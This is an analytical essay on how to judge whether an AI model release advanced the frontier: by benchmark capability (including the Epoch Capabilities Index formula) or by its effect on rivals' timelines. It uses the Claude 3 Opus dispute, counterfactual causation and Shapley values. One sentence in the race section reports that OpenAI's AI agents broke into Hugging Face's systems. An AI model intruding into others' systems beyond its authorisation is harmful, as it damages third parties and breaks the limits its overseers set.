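# Judging whether an AI release advanced the frontier by its effect on competitors

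## What is the AI frontier, and what counts as advancing it?

The AI frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given time. The term usually refers to general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which can write, program, answer questions and do many other kinds of work. Because the label depends on how a model compares with others at the time, a model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary today.

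AI companies, their employees and their critics often ask whether a new model advances the frontier. Some people answer by measuring what the model can do. Others count the release as an advance if it makes competing companies move faster than they otherwise would have.

### Frontier models and the labs that build them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit established in 2023, gives a more exact definition of a frontier model in *Our mission*. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule) or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad so that more companies could contribute to its work.

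Because the Forum's rule is broad, a company can be at the frontier without advancing it. Suppose a company releases a model in June that beats every model more than a year old but loses to a competitor's model from March. By that rule the June model is a frontier model, but the best model on the market is no better in July than it was in May.

People in the field call a company that trains models at or near the frontier a lab, even if it also runs a search engine or a social network. The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on its website. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at the US frontier and xAI and Meta near it.

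Labs sometimes finish models long before they release them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. By March 2023, when it published *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, reasoning that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It therefore helps to distinguish the frontier, which includes models that only their makers can use, from the public frontier, which includes only released models. Outsiders can usually measure only the public frontier.

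### Why some people fear a race

The leading US labs are so close together that one that slows down can lose its place within a few months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay to his company's next model "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

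In what are usually called race dynamics, each lab sets its speed partly by how fast it believes its rivals are going. When one lab launches a model, a second can bring its own launch forward for fear of losing customers, investors and staff. The first lab then sees its lead shrink and hurries in turn. This can happen even if no lab wants a faster race. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everybody held back.

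People who fear a race worry most that labs will cut safety work short. This work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, checking whether they behave as intended and protecting them from theft. It takes time and customers see little of it, so a lab in a hurry can easily shorten it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom", and argued that labs should improve capabilities slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

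A race also leaves everyone outside the labs with less time to respond. Legislators have to write rules, companies have to repair software that new models can break into, and the public has to decide what uses it will accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities, Axios reported. He was speaking after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

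In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Agreement among so many insiders is good evidence that the labs feel this pressure, but much weaker evidence of how much safety testing any lab has cut.

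Not everyone who worries about the race wants the leaders to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks a leading lab can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that a leader can speed up the rest of the field but doesn't think the leader's influence on safety justifies the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate, and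 that a lab could set an example from second place.

### Two ways to define an advance

A release advances the frontier under a capability-based definition if the model does better than earlier models on some measure of ability. Under an effect-based definition, it does so if it makes competitors move faster than they would have without it.

The capability-based definition compares existing models, while the effect-based definition compares the world in which the release happened with a counterfactual world in which it did not, which nobody can observe. "Faster" means that a rival reaches given levels of capability sooner. An early launch does not prove this, because the rival may have shipped something it had almost finished.

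Applying the capability-based definition requires choosing a measure. Single benchmarks are the most direct, but most test narrow tasks, and Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which top scores no longer separate the best models. Developers can also train models to score well on the tests without improving the underlying abilities as much, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Composite indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combine many benchmarks so that they last longer and depend less on any one of them. Another measure is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. According to Third Way, a US think tank, this is the most common way for laws to define frontier models. Compute is easy to count, and more of it generally produces a better model, but it is an input, and a lab with better algorithms can get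 more from the same amount. None of these measures includes a product's price or ease of use, the attention its launch draws, or how other labs respond.

The ECI will come up again, so it is worth knowing how Epoch calculates it. Epoch AI, in its *Overview*, gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. From all the results together, Epoch estimates a capability \(C\) for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty \(D\) and a slope \(\alpha\). The formula, which appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

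\[
\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}.
\]

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the benchmark's slope, the faster scores rise with capability near that level. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the slope is 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. On WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

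The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test, in that it should capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. According to Epoch, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete.

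Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field, and that developers can inflate their scores by optimising for the component benchmarks. Estimates also shift when Epoch adds new results, so a lead of a point or less may disappear in the next update. Most important here, Epoch calculates the ECI from benchmark results alone. It makes no assumptions about who released a model, when, or with how much compute, and it doesn't consider how rivals reacted.

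Two invented releases show how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose the best public model has an ECI of 160. In spring, one lab releases Wren, which has an ECI of 157. Wren is free and pleasant to use, and millions of people try it in the first week. Executives at every rival lab panic, move staff and computing power to their own models, and reach the next levels of capability four months earlier than they would have without Wren. In autumn, another lab releases Heron, which has an ECI of 170. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.21, the formula gives scores of 50% for the previous best model, 35% for Wren and 89% for Heron. But Heron's maker sells it at a high price to a few engineering firms, the other labs are already training models of similar strength, and none of them changes its plans.

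Only Heron advances the frontier under the capability-based definition, and only Wren does under the effect-based definition. Neither definition is wrong, because they answer different questions. The example is clear-cut only because its author can stipulate what rivals would have done without each release, which would have to be estimated for a real one.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, some critics complained that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 in certain respects and that Anthropic had therefore broken its word not to push the frontier. The forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* calls this view too narrow and considers how the release would affect investment. It argues that if OpenAI alone had the best product, investors could expect OpenAI to charge high prices in a large market, but with several comparable products, they could not tell who would win and would have to split their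 money. The critics were comparing test results, which cannot settle this prediction about the market. The prediction is open to challenge, since a second strong product might also persuade investors that the whole field deserves more money.

### What a lab promises when it promises restraint

The choice of definition matters most when a lab makes a commitment, such as a promise not to advance the frontier. If the lab defines advancing the frontier by capability, it must hold back any model that beats the best existing one, but it may launch a second-best model with as much publicity as it likes. Wren keeps this promise and Heron breaks it. If the lab defines it by effect on competitors, it may release the strongest model as long as rivals will not speed up in response, but it must hold back a weaker one that would alarm them. If the lab does not say which definition it is using, it can keep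 its promise in one sense while its supporters believe it has broken it in the other.

Which meaning is better depends on what the promise is for. People who fear that a model will help criminals break into hospitals care about what the model can do, and much less about how rivals react. For people who fear the race between developers, a capability limit is at best a proxy for rivals' reactions, useful if better models also tend to make rivals rush more.

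The definitions also differ in how hard it is to check whether a lab kept its promise. A lab can run benchmarks on its own model before launch, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests afterwards. They may still disagree about the measure, and a lab that wants to look restrained can pick one on which it trails. Whether a lab has kept an effect-based promise depends on decisions that other companies make later, partly in secret. A lab accused of breaking it can always reply that its rivals would have sped up anyway.

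Lotz reports that in November 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would try out a 14-day waiting period after training each model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Japanese news site Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), paraphrased the condition as covering models that raise the state-of-the-art level of performance, which is a capability-based reading. That reading suits the rule because Amodei presented the wait as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and the concern there is what the model itself can do. An effect-based reading would hardly be workable because the 14 days begin when training ends. Rivals may not yet know that the model exists, so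 Anthropic could not use their reactions to decide whether the wait applies.

A promise about releases raises the same difficulty, because the lab has to decide before launch, while the effect it has promised to avoid happens afterwards, at other companies. If nobody can foresee how rivals will react, the effect-based definition may help historians judge past releases but gives little guidance to a lab deciding whether to launch.

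## Why did people start judging releases by their effect on rivals?

As early as 2022, Anthropic had to decide whether to launch a model without knowing how rivals would react. The model was apparently better than anything the public could use, and Anthropic did not release it. The explanation it gave in 2023 became the starting point of the best-documented dispute over whether to judge a release by the model's capabilities or by its effect on other labs. The dispute peaked in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus.

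### A wish about speed, a test of ability

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research (work that makes AI systems better at tasks of any sort) because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It said it also tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing the methods behind them. As an example, it said it had held Claude back in 2022 and started deploying it once the gap to the public state of the art was smaller.

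The wish is about the pace of the whole field. If a lab publishes a better training method, other labs can copy it and reach the next level of capability sooner. A demonstration gives away less, but it shows rivals what is possible and may frighten them into hurrying. Either way, much of the harm comes from how others respond. Anthropic also warned in the same document that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems.

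However, Anthropic's test compared Claude's abilities with those of the best public model, which the company could do before a launch. Anthropic did not claim to know how OpenAI or Google would react. Even if the gap was small, rivals could still react to Claude's price or publicity, or simply to the arrival of another well-funded competitor.

Anthropic also did not say how small the gap had to be. By this test, it could have released a model slightly better than anything on the market, which would have advanced the public frontier a little. The omission hardly mattered for the first Claude, because OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 six days after Anthropic published its explanation.

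It is hard to know what Anthropic achieved by waiting to release Claude. If a public Claude in the summer of 2022 would have set off the same rush as OpenAI's ChatGPT did that November, then waiting delayed the rush by several months, and only because no other lab launched first. If a public Claude would have drawn little notice, waiting lost Anthropic some early customers and did not change any other lab's pace. Under the capability-based definition, releasing Claude in 2022 would clearly have advanced the public frontier. Applying the effect-based definition requires knowing how a launch that never happened would have gone.

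### Amodei's defence in 2023

Amodei used the effect-based standard to defend Anthropic in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that Anthropic might be drawing more attention to the whole field. Amodei conceded that the costs were "not zero", but thought Anthropic had been relatively responsible because "we didn't cause the big acceleration" of late 2022 and early 2023. He said Google's reaction might be ten times more important than anything else. After the acceleration, he said, Anthropic "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". Later in the interview he called the excitement over ChatGPT a "starting gun" for Chinese developers as well.

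Amodei was assigning responsibility according to who had made everyone else speed up, regardless of how well Claude scored. His answer also implies that restraint matters less after another lab has started the race. The argument is partly reasonable, because if Google was already hurrying in response to ChatGPT, one more chatbot from a smaller company would probably have added little pressure. But Amodei was defending his own company, and he gave no evidence for the factor of ten, which is best taken as a figure of speech.

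Another of his answers in the interview weakens the defence. He told Patel that the strongest source of acceleration was growing investment in the field, as people saw how much economic value AI had. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold. A lab that did not start the race could still bring more money into it by showing investors another good product.

Anthropic's strategy gave people another reason to look at its effect on rivals. Amodei said that part of the company's theory of how it would do good was "to make other organizations more like us", for instance by getting them to take up the same kinds of safety research. If Anthropic wants credit for safety work that other labs do because of its example, critics can fairly ask what else its example leads them to do.

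### How good was Claude 3 Opus?

Anthropic released the Claude 3 family on 4 March 2024, with Opus as the largest of three models. It said Opus beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also said it believed that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. The press picked up the comparison with rivals. Slashdot announced in its headline that the new Claude had beaten GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra on some benchmarks, and its summary called the launch a new high-water mark, "at least on paper", for commercial conversational AI.

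People who checked the scores found that Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was then almost a year old. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and a November 2023 version of it beat Opus on every benchmark where both had published results. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model.

The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search helps little. Opus scored 50.4% and an older GPT-4 scored 35.7%. Specialists in the relevant field score 65% to 75%. Nobody had published a GPQA score for GPT-4 Turbo. One independent tester gave several models 267 word-grouping puzzles from the *New York Times*, with one attempt at each. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3, and the next model 17.7.

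Benchmarks did not settle whether a release had advanced the frontier, even for people who trusted them. One commentator concluded from the scores that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, then used it in place of GPT-4 for a full day's work. Claude 3 seemed noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning, although it had scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on tests of both. The commentator kept the original conclusion but added that Claude 3 Opus was advancing the frontier "at least a little".

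### The commitment that nobody wrote down

The scores interested people mainly because many believed that Anthropic had promised to hold back. The most prominent of these was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He understood from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". According to a critic who saw Moskovitz's remark, it later disappeared from the web. It now circulates in other people's quotations.

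The pseudonymous writer Gwern then reported a similar conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. As Gwern understood the policy, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best models to the public. It would wait for another lab to raise the standard and then catch up, to avoid either contributing to a race or becoming irrelevant. Gwern thought the first two Claude releases fit this policy, since Claude 2 was still substantially weaker than GPT-4.

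Moskovitz's phrase concerns what a launched model can do and does not mention rivals. Gwern's version gives a similar rule and its purpose, which is to avoid feeding a race. Amodei had said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that he thought Anthropic should stay reasonably close to the state of the art but should not build models far bigger than other organisations' or try to ramp up excitement about giant models. A lab following this view would have to consider the effects of its marketing as well as its benchmark scores.

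Nobody in the dispute produced a written pledge, and Anthropic issued no statement that settled what it had promised. More than a year after the launch, critics were still asking for such a statement. One employee recalled studying the company's strategy before joining and never getting the impression that it had ruled out advancing the state of the art. The employee wrote that the strategy was looser than that, and was to think carefully about when to release and to advance capabilities in order to do safety work. A critic who raised the subject with several employees reported that they described holding back as a de facto priority in earlier years but denied that it had ever been an explicit commitment.

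Some defenders pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had published in September 2023. In it the company promised to scale up its models only as fast as it could put matching safety measures in place. A rule of this kind takes no account of whether a model is better than its competitors or whether it alarms them, so defenders read the policy as open notice that Anthropic would push the frontier when it judged this safe. Critics replied that the text was just as compatible with staying behind, and that a company which had changed its mind should have announced the change. (Anthropic has since loosened the policy itself, on the ground, PC Gamer reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".)

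The critics' complaint was largely about trust. They argued that people had supported Anthropic, and perhaps gone to work there, because they believed it would not race. One critic thought the launch was misleading either way: if Opus did not outperform its peers, Anthropic should not have claimed it did, and if it did, Anthropic had let people believe something false about its plans. Critics also cited a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern saw no direct contradiction there, because a lab can train a model far ahead of everyone else's without releasing it publicly.

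Defenders answered that Anthropic's critics were treating an intention as a promise. One wrote that the line about the rate of progress was a single remark in a long post, that wishing for something is weaker than committing to it, and that it was unfair that critics had even made a song about the line. Critics replied that Moskovitz and Gwern were very different people who had independently understood the line the same way, that some employees had shared that understanding, and that the misunderstanding, if it was one, had always worked in Anthropic's favour.

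The two recollections are good evidence that in 2022 Amodei described an intention to stay slightly behind with public releases. They are much weaker evidence of a binding commitment, because listeners easily remember a plan as firmer than the speaker made it. One participant suggested that the intention lapsed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps after ChatGPT's release. That would fit Amodei's remark to Patel about changing course once the ecosystem had changed, though he did not say he had dropped a release policy.

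### Would OpenAI move sooner?

Whatever Anthropic had promised, the argument soon turned to how the launch would affect OpenAI. One critic wrote that OpenAI was now under much more pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, or failing that an interim model, to regain prestige and market share. The critic argued that a lab that did not want a race should not prompt headlines about beating its rivals. But the critic also judged Opus at most a modest improvement and thought it better that Anthropic had launched it after Google's Gemini than before.

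Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, tried to break down the phrase "race dynamics". If OpenAI released its next model three months early, it would have to save that time in the initial training on large amounts of data, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, safety testing, or product development. Riggs expected OpenAI to leave both kinds of training alone because it needed a model better than Claude 3, so it might cut safety testing or product development instead. On this account, OpenAI would have an equally capable model on the same day but test it less before release, which people who fear a race would mind just as much.

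Riggs nevertheless thought Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner, because Opus was not far enough ahead to give OpenAI much reason for drastic changes. Google had published results for Gemini Ultra before the launch, so any effect of Claude 3 had to come from abilities specific to it. Riggs would have expected a stronger reaction if Anthropic had released something as good as the model OpenAI was planning for the following January. OpenAI might still invest less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead, but Anthropic was only partly responsible for the smaller lead, since Google DeepMind was close behind too. Riggs also thought Anthropic had helped by pushing OpenAI towards more alignment research and firmer safety commitments.

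Rivals can learn from a release even if it doesn't frighten them, and Riggs treats this as a separate risk. Some years earlier, OpenAI had offered a version of GPT that could insert text into the middle of a passage, which was puzzling because GPT models write only from left to right. An outside observer guessed that OpenAI had rearranged its training texts so that the missing middle came last, after a special marker. Knowing that the feature existed was enough to suggest how to build it. Riggs guessed that OpenAI already knew whatever Claude 3 might have taught it, and estimated that the release would bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst. Both estimates come from someone outside OpenAI, as Riggs acknowledged about the first.

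The post *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that comparable products split investors' money, and it illustrates the effect with figures. It compares a case where investors give OpenAI some amount \(X\) with one where OpenAI and Anthropic get \(X/3\). The figures are only illustrative, but they imply that OpenAI would receive at most a third of what it would otherwise have had, and that the industry's total would also fall. If this is right, the release slowed Anthropic's main rival. The post acknowledges that more strong competitors could make an agreement to stop development harder to reach, but says no such agreement is in prospect.

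The argument's weak point is its assumption about where the money would have gone otherwise. Other participants doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise capital. One thought the venture capital would have gone to another AI start-up and that Google would have spent its money on its own AI work. And if total funding was growing as fast as Amodei expected, OpenAI could get a smaller share and still have more to spend than before.

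### What each definition implies about the launch

By Anthropic's own comparison, Opus advanced the frontier, since it beat the original GPT-4. It did not beat GPT-4 Turbo on any benchmark that both were tested on, though it may have been better on GPQA and in the everyday use that one commentator tried. A fair judgment based on capability is that Opus was a small advance in some kinds of work and none in others. That would break a promise never to advance the frontier but could well be consistent with a promise not to advance it "meaningfully". Any lab that makes the second promise should say in advance which benchmarks it will use and how large a lead it will accept.

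Judging Claude 3 by its effect on rivals means asking whether it made OpenAI, Google or anyone else move faster, and nobody outside those companies knew their schedules before the launch. Critics inferred that OpenAI was under pressure, but a company under pressure may not change its schedule. The defenders had the better argument about this launch, because Opus was barely ahead, if at all, and OpenAI and Google were already competing hard. It is much less clear how rivals changed their plans over the following years, once they had to account for Anthropic as a third leading lab.

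## How can "this release sped up competitors" be stated precisely?

People disagreed about whether Claude 3 would make OpenAI hurry, but few said what would count as hurrying. To state the claim precisely, they needed to name a rival and a level of capability, then compare two dates.

Let \(T_r(c)\) be the date on which rival \(r\) reached capability level \(c\), and let \(T_r^0(c)\) be the date on which it would have reached that level if the release had not taken place. The rival's gain from the release, at that level, is

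\[
G_r(c) = T_r^0(c) - T_r(c).
\]

Suppose a rival of Wren's maker reached an ECI of 165 in October but would have reached it the following February without Wren. The rival's gain is four months. A gain of zero means the release did not change when the rival reached that level. A negative gain means the release slowed the rival down, as Claude 3 would have slowed OpenAI if it had drawn away OpenAI's investors.

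"This release sped up competitors" is a claim about timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* discusses Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thought common sense would deny that the rain caused the fire but accept that it caused the delay. Similarly, a release that brings a rival's model forward by a month has caused it to arrive earlier, even if the rival would have built it anyway.

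The formula shows where two people who disagree may mean different things, but it can't settle their dispute by itself, because someone still has to estimate \(T^0\).

### What the formula leaves open

A release rarely affects every rival equally, so it is better to give each rival's gain separately than to average them. If a start-up gains a year from a release and a leading lab gains nothing, the average is six months, which is true of neither. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on whom a lab holds up by keeping a model back, illustrates these unequal effects with R1. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in January 2025. DeepSeek let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the model, along with six smaller versions. Several kinds of user could then get an adequate substitute without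 waiting for any US lab, and how much each gained depended on what it already had and could run.

The date on which a rival "reached" a level is also ambiguous. The same paper recommends recording four dates for each model: when its developer announces it, when people can use it on the developer's servers, when they can download it, and when a particular user has it working. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, announced its Kimi K3 model and offered access on 16 July 2026, but published the weights eleven days later. For a closed lab, the date on which it finished the model internally matters more. Anthropic, for example, had the first Claude for almost a year before releasing it. People have to use the same kind of date for \(T\) and \(T^0\).

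The baseline is harder to specify. Courts usually decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that this "but-for" test can be vague. Suppose someone negligently destroys a life preserver and a sailor drowns because there isn't one. To apply the test, we have to decide what would have happened if the person hadn't destroyed it. The life preserver might have been there when the sailor needed it, or heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway.

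A launch also has several possible alternatives. The lab might never have released the model, might have released it a month later, or might have released it on the same day with no publicity. Suppose a rival gains three months compared with no launch at all. If the lab would otherwise have launched a month later, with the same effect, the gain is only about one month. Both figures are correct for their own baselines. Some philosophers build the baseline into the meaning of "cause". They would say that a shoplifter's stealing a coconut cake *rather than leaving empty-handed* caused her allergic reaction, but her stealing it *rather than paying for it* did not. Claims that a release sped up competitors need a similar "rather than" phrase.

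The time span matters because a release can have one effect on a rival's next model and another on the model after that. Comparing dates directly at each later level avoids a problem with tracing a chain in which the launch alarmed a rival, the rival's launch alarmed a third lab, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis defined causation through such chains, but suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the duck and the duck allowed the walk to continue, yet it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Similarly, a launch could lead a rival to hurry, the hurry could lead to an accident, and the accident could persuade everyone to slow down.

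The claim must also specify how large a gain counts. If one day is enough, almost any release speeds up some competitor, since someone there will have read the announcement and changed something. Legal theorists had the same problem when they tried to repair the but-for test by asking whether the harm would have occurred exactly when, where and how it did. If the harm is described in enough detail, almost anything counts as a cause of it. A sensible minimum is at least as large as the likely error in the estimate of \(T^0\), which may be several months for an outsider.

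Whether a lab meant to speed up its rivals is a separate question from whether it did. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, contrasted two views of blame. Under what he called the Causal View, blame depends partly on the harm a person actually did. Under the Kantian View, which he favoured, it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. A lab that times a launch to panic a competitor, and fails, is as much to blame under the Kantian View as a lab that succeeds, even though its competitor gains nothing. Intent is therefore best left out of the definition and considered when judging the lab.

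The rival's managers choose to hurry, so one might say that they caused the acceleration and the release did not. In their 1959 account of the ordinary idea of a cause, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave great weight to free choices like this one. They also thought people pick out as the cause whatever departs from the normal course of events. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* found that experiments support both principles. In Anglo-American law, however, another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if, among other conditions, that person acted independently of any motive the defendant supplied. A rival that hurries because of a launch does not meet that condition, while one that had already decided to hurry may. Because people tend to pick out unusual events as causes, they may attribute a rush to one startling launch and overlook steady growth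 in spending that mattered as much.

### Four versions of the claim

People who say that a release sped up competitors may mean any of four things.

The weakest version of the claim is that a rival reacted visibly, for example when its chief executive sent an urgent memo or moved engineers to a new project. This version is the easiest to check and often the only one with direct evidence. But a company can announce an emergency and still finish its next model on the original date, and it can change its plans without announcing it.

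A second version is that a rival released a model earlier than planned. This can happen without any faster development. Suppose a rival's best internal model improves by one ECI point a month, and the rival plans to launch at 160 in month 12. Another lab's release prompts it to launch in month 9 instead, with a model at 157. The public gets a new model three months early, but the rival would have reached 157 in month 9 anyway. The cut in safety testing that Riggs thought possible at OpenAI would also bring a release forward without speeding up development.

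The effect-based definition requires the third version, that a rival developed models faster. This is hard to verify because the rival may not release its first model to reach a given level.

The strongest version is that the whole field reached later milestones sooner. Let \(F(c)\) be the date on which the first lab reaches level \(c\), and \(F^0(c)\) the date on which that would have happened without the release. The field's gain is \(F^0(c) - F(c)\), which can be much smaller than a single rival's gain. Suppose that without the release, lab X would reach an ECI of 170 in month 20 and lab Y in month 26. A third lab's release leads Y to speed up and reach 170 in month 21. Y has gained five months, but the field has gained nothing, because X still gets there first. If Y had reached 170 in month 18, it would have gained eight months and the field two.

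Which version of the claim matters depends on the worry. For people who fear that labs will skimp on testing, an early release is bad enough, even if nobody develops anything faster. For people who want legislators and the public to have more time before very capable models exist, how much the whole field sped up matters most. Evidence of an urgent memo establishes only the weakest version, and a critic needs further evidence for each of the others.

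### One early launch, three possible futures

A rival known to have launched three months early could still make very different gains later. Suppose it had planned launches in months 12, 24 and 36, each with a set level of capability, and it keeps to those levels.

| Schedule | First launch | Second launch | Third launch | Gains in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 12 | 24 | 36 | none |
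| One-off pull-forward | 9 | 24 | 36 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Lasting shift | 9 | 21 | 33 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Faster rate | 9 | 18 | 27 | 3, 6, 9 |

A pull-forward would make sense if the rival's first model was almost ready and its second had to wait for something the rival could not hurry, such as a chip delivery. A lasting shift would follow if the same team built both models and started the second as soon as it finished the first. The faster rate needs a lasting change, such as more money, more staff or a better way of working, that shortens every cycle from twelve months to nine.

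After the first launch, the three schedules look the same. Someone who had seen the rival's original plan could tell that it had gained three months, but not which schedule it was on. By the tenth launch, the rival would be back on its original plan under the pull-forward schedule, three months ahead of it with a lasting shift, and thirty months ahead at the faster rate.

Only someone who knew the lab's original plan could tell from the second launch whether the speedup lasted. An outsider who sees launches in months 9 and 21 cannot tell whether the release caused a lasting shift or the lab had always planned those dates. A pull-forward leaves a gap of fifteen months between the first launch and the second, but a failed training run could do the same. Any estimate of how many months ChatGPT saved, for instance, has to assume one of these schedules or a mixture of them.

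### When two labs release in the same week

Now suppose that labs A and B launch in the same week. Either launch alone would have led a third lab, C, to reach its next level three months sooner. C cannot speed up by more than three months, so the two launches together speed it up by only three months.

If A had not launched, C would still have hurried because of B, so the but-for test gives A's launch an effect of zero. B's launch also gets zero, for the same reason. But if neither had launched, C would have taken three months longer. Cases like this, where each of several causes is enough to produce the effect, are called overdetermination.

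The same problem arises in law when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. Hart and Honoré wrote that in such cases the necessary-condition test "must break down altogether" unless a test of sufficiency supplements it. Under one such test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of *some* set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each fire passes because it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. By the same reasoning, each launch was a cause of C's hurry. Courts likewise hold both fire-starters liable when both are culpable. Lewis thought such cases were a poor test of any theory because people had no clear judgments about them.

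Both launches caused C's three-month gain, but that does not tell us how many months to credit to each. Crediting each with all three gives a total of six, twice what C gained.

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the total among the launches. It takes every possible order in which the launches could happen one at a time, and credits each launch with the average of what it adds when its turn comes. Here, whichever launch goes first adds three months and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5 months. The shares can also be unequal. If B's launch alone would have added only one month, A would add three months when first and two when second, while B would add one when first and nothing when second. A's share would be 2.5 months and B's half a month, which still adds up to three.

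*Shapley values* (2019), an essay that argues for the method over simple but-for reasoning, lists its main properties. The shares always add up to the total, equivalent participants get equal shares, the order of events does not matter, and a participant who makes no difference in any combination gets nothing. The essay's examples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Neither made a difference by the but-for test, since the other would have invented it anyway, but each has a Shapley share of one half. Similarly, if ten people each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and one copy is enough to do all the damage, each is responsible for a tenth of it.

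The method also corrects the opposite error, which is counting the same speedup twice. If C would have ignored either launch alone but sped up by three months after seeing both, the but-for test would attribute three months to each lab, six in total. The Shapley shares are again 1.5 months each.

However, to divide the gain between two launches, Shapley sharing requires us to know what C would have done after both, after A's alone, after B's alone and after neither. With five launches there are 32 combinations, and only one of them happens. A's share also depends on which launches we count. If we add a third, equally alarming launch, A's share falls from 1.5 months to one. A lab could therefore make its share look smaller by releasing in a week with many other launches.

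A but-for comparison is also a better guide to what a lab should do next than Shapley shares, which are more useful for dividing responsibility after the event. If B has already launched and C is already hurrying as fast as it can, A's launch on Thursday won't speed C up any further, so it would be odd for A to hold back because of its 1.5-month share. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* uses a rescue case from Parfit to argue against dividing up totals this way. A hundred people are in danger, and you and three others can save them. Suppose that all four of you have to take part, and that you could save fifty other people alone instead. Your equal share of the joint rescue is twenty-five lives, so if you went by shares you would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die.

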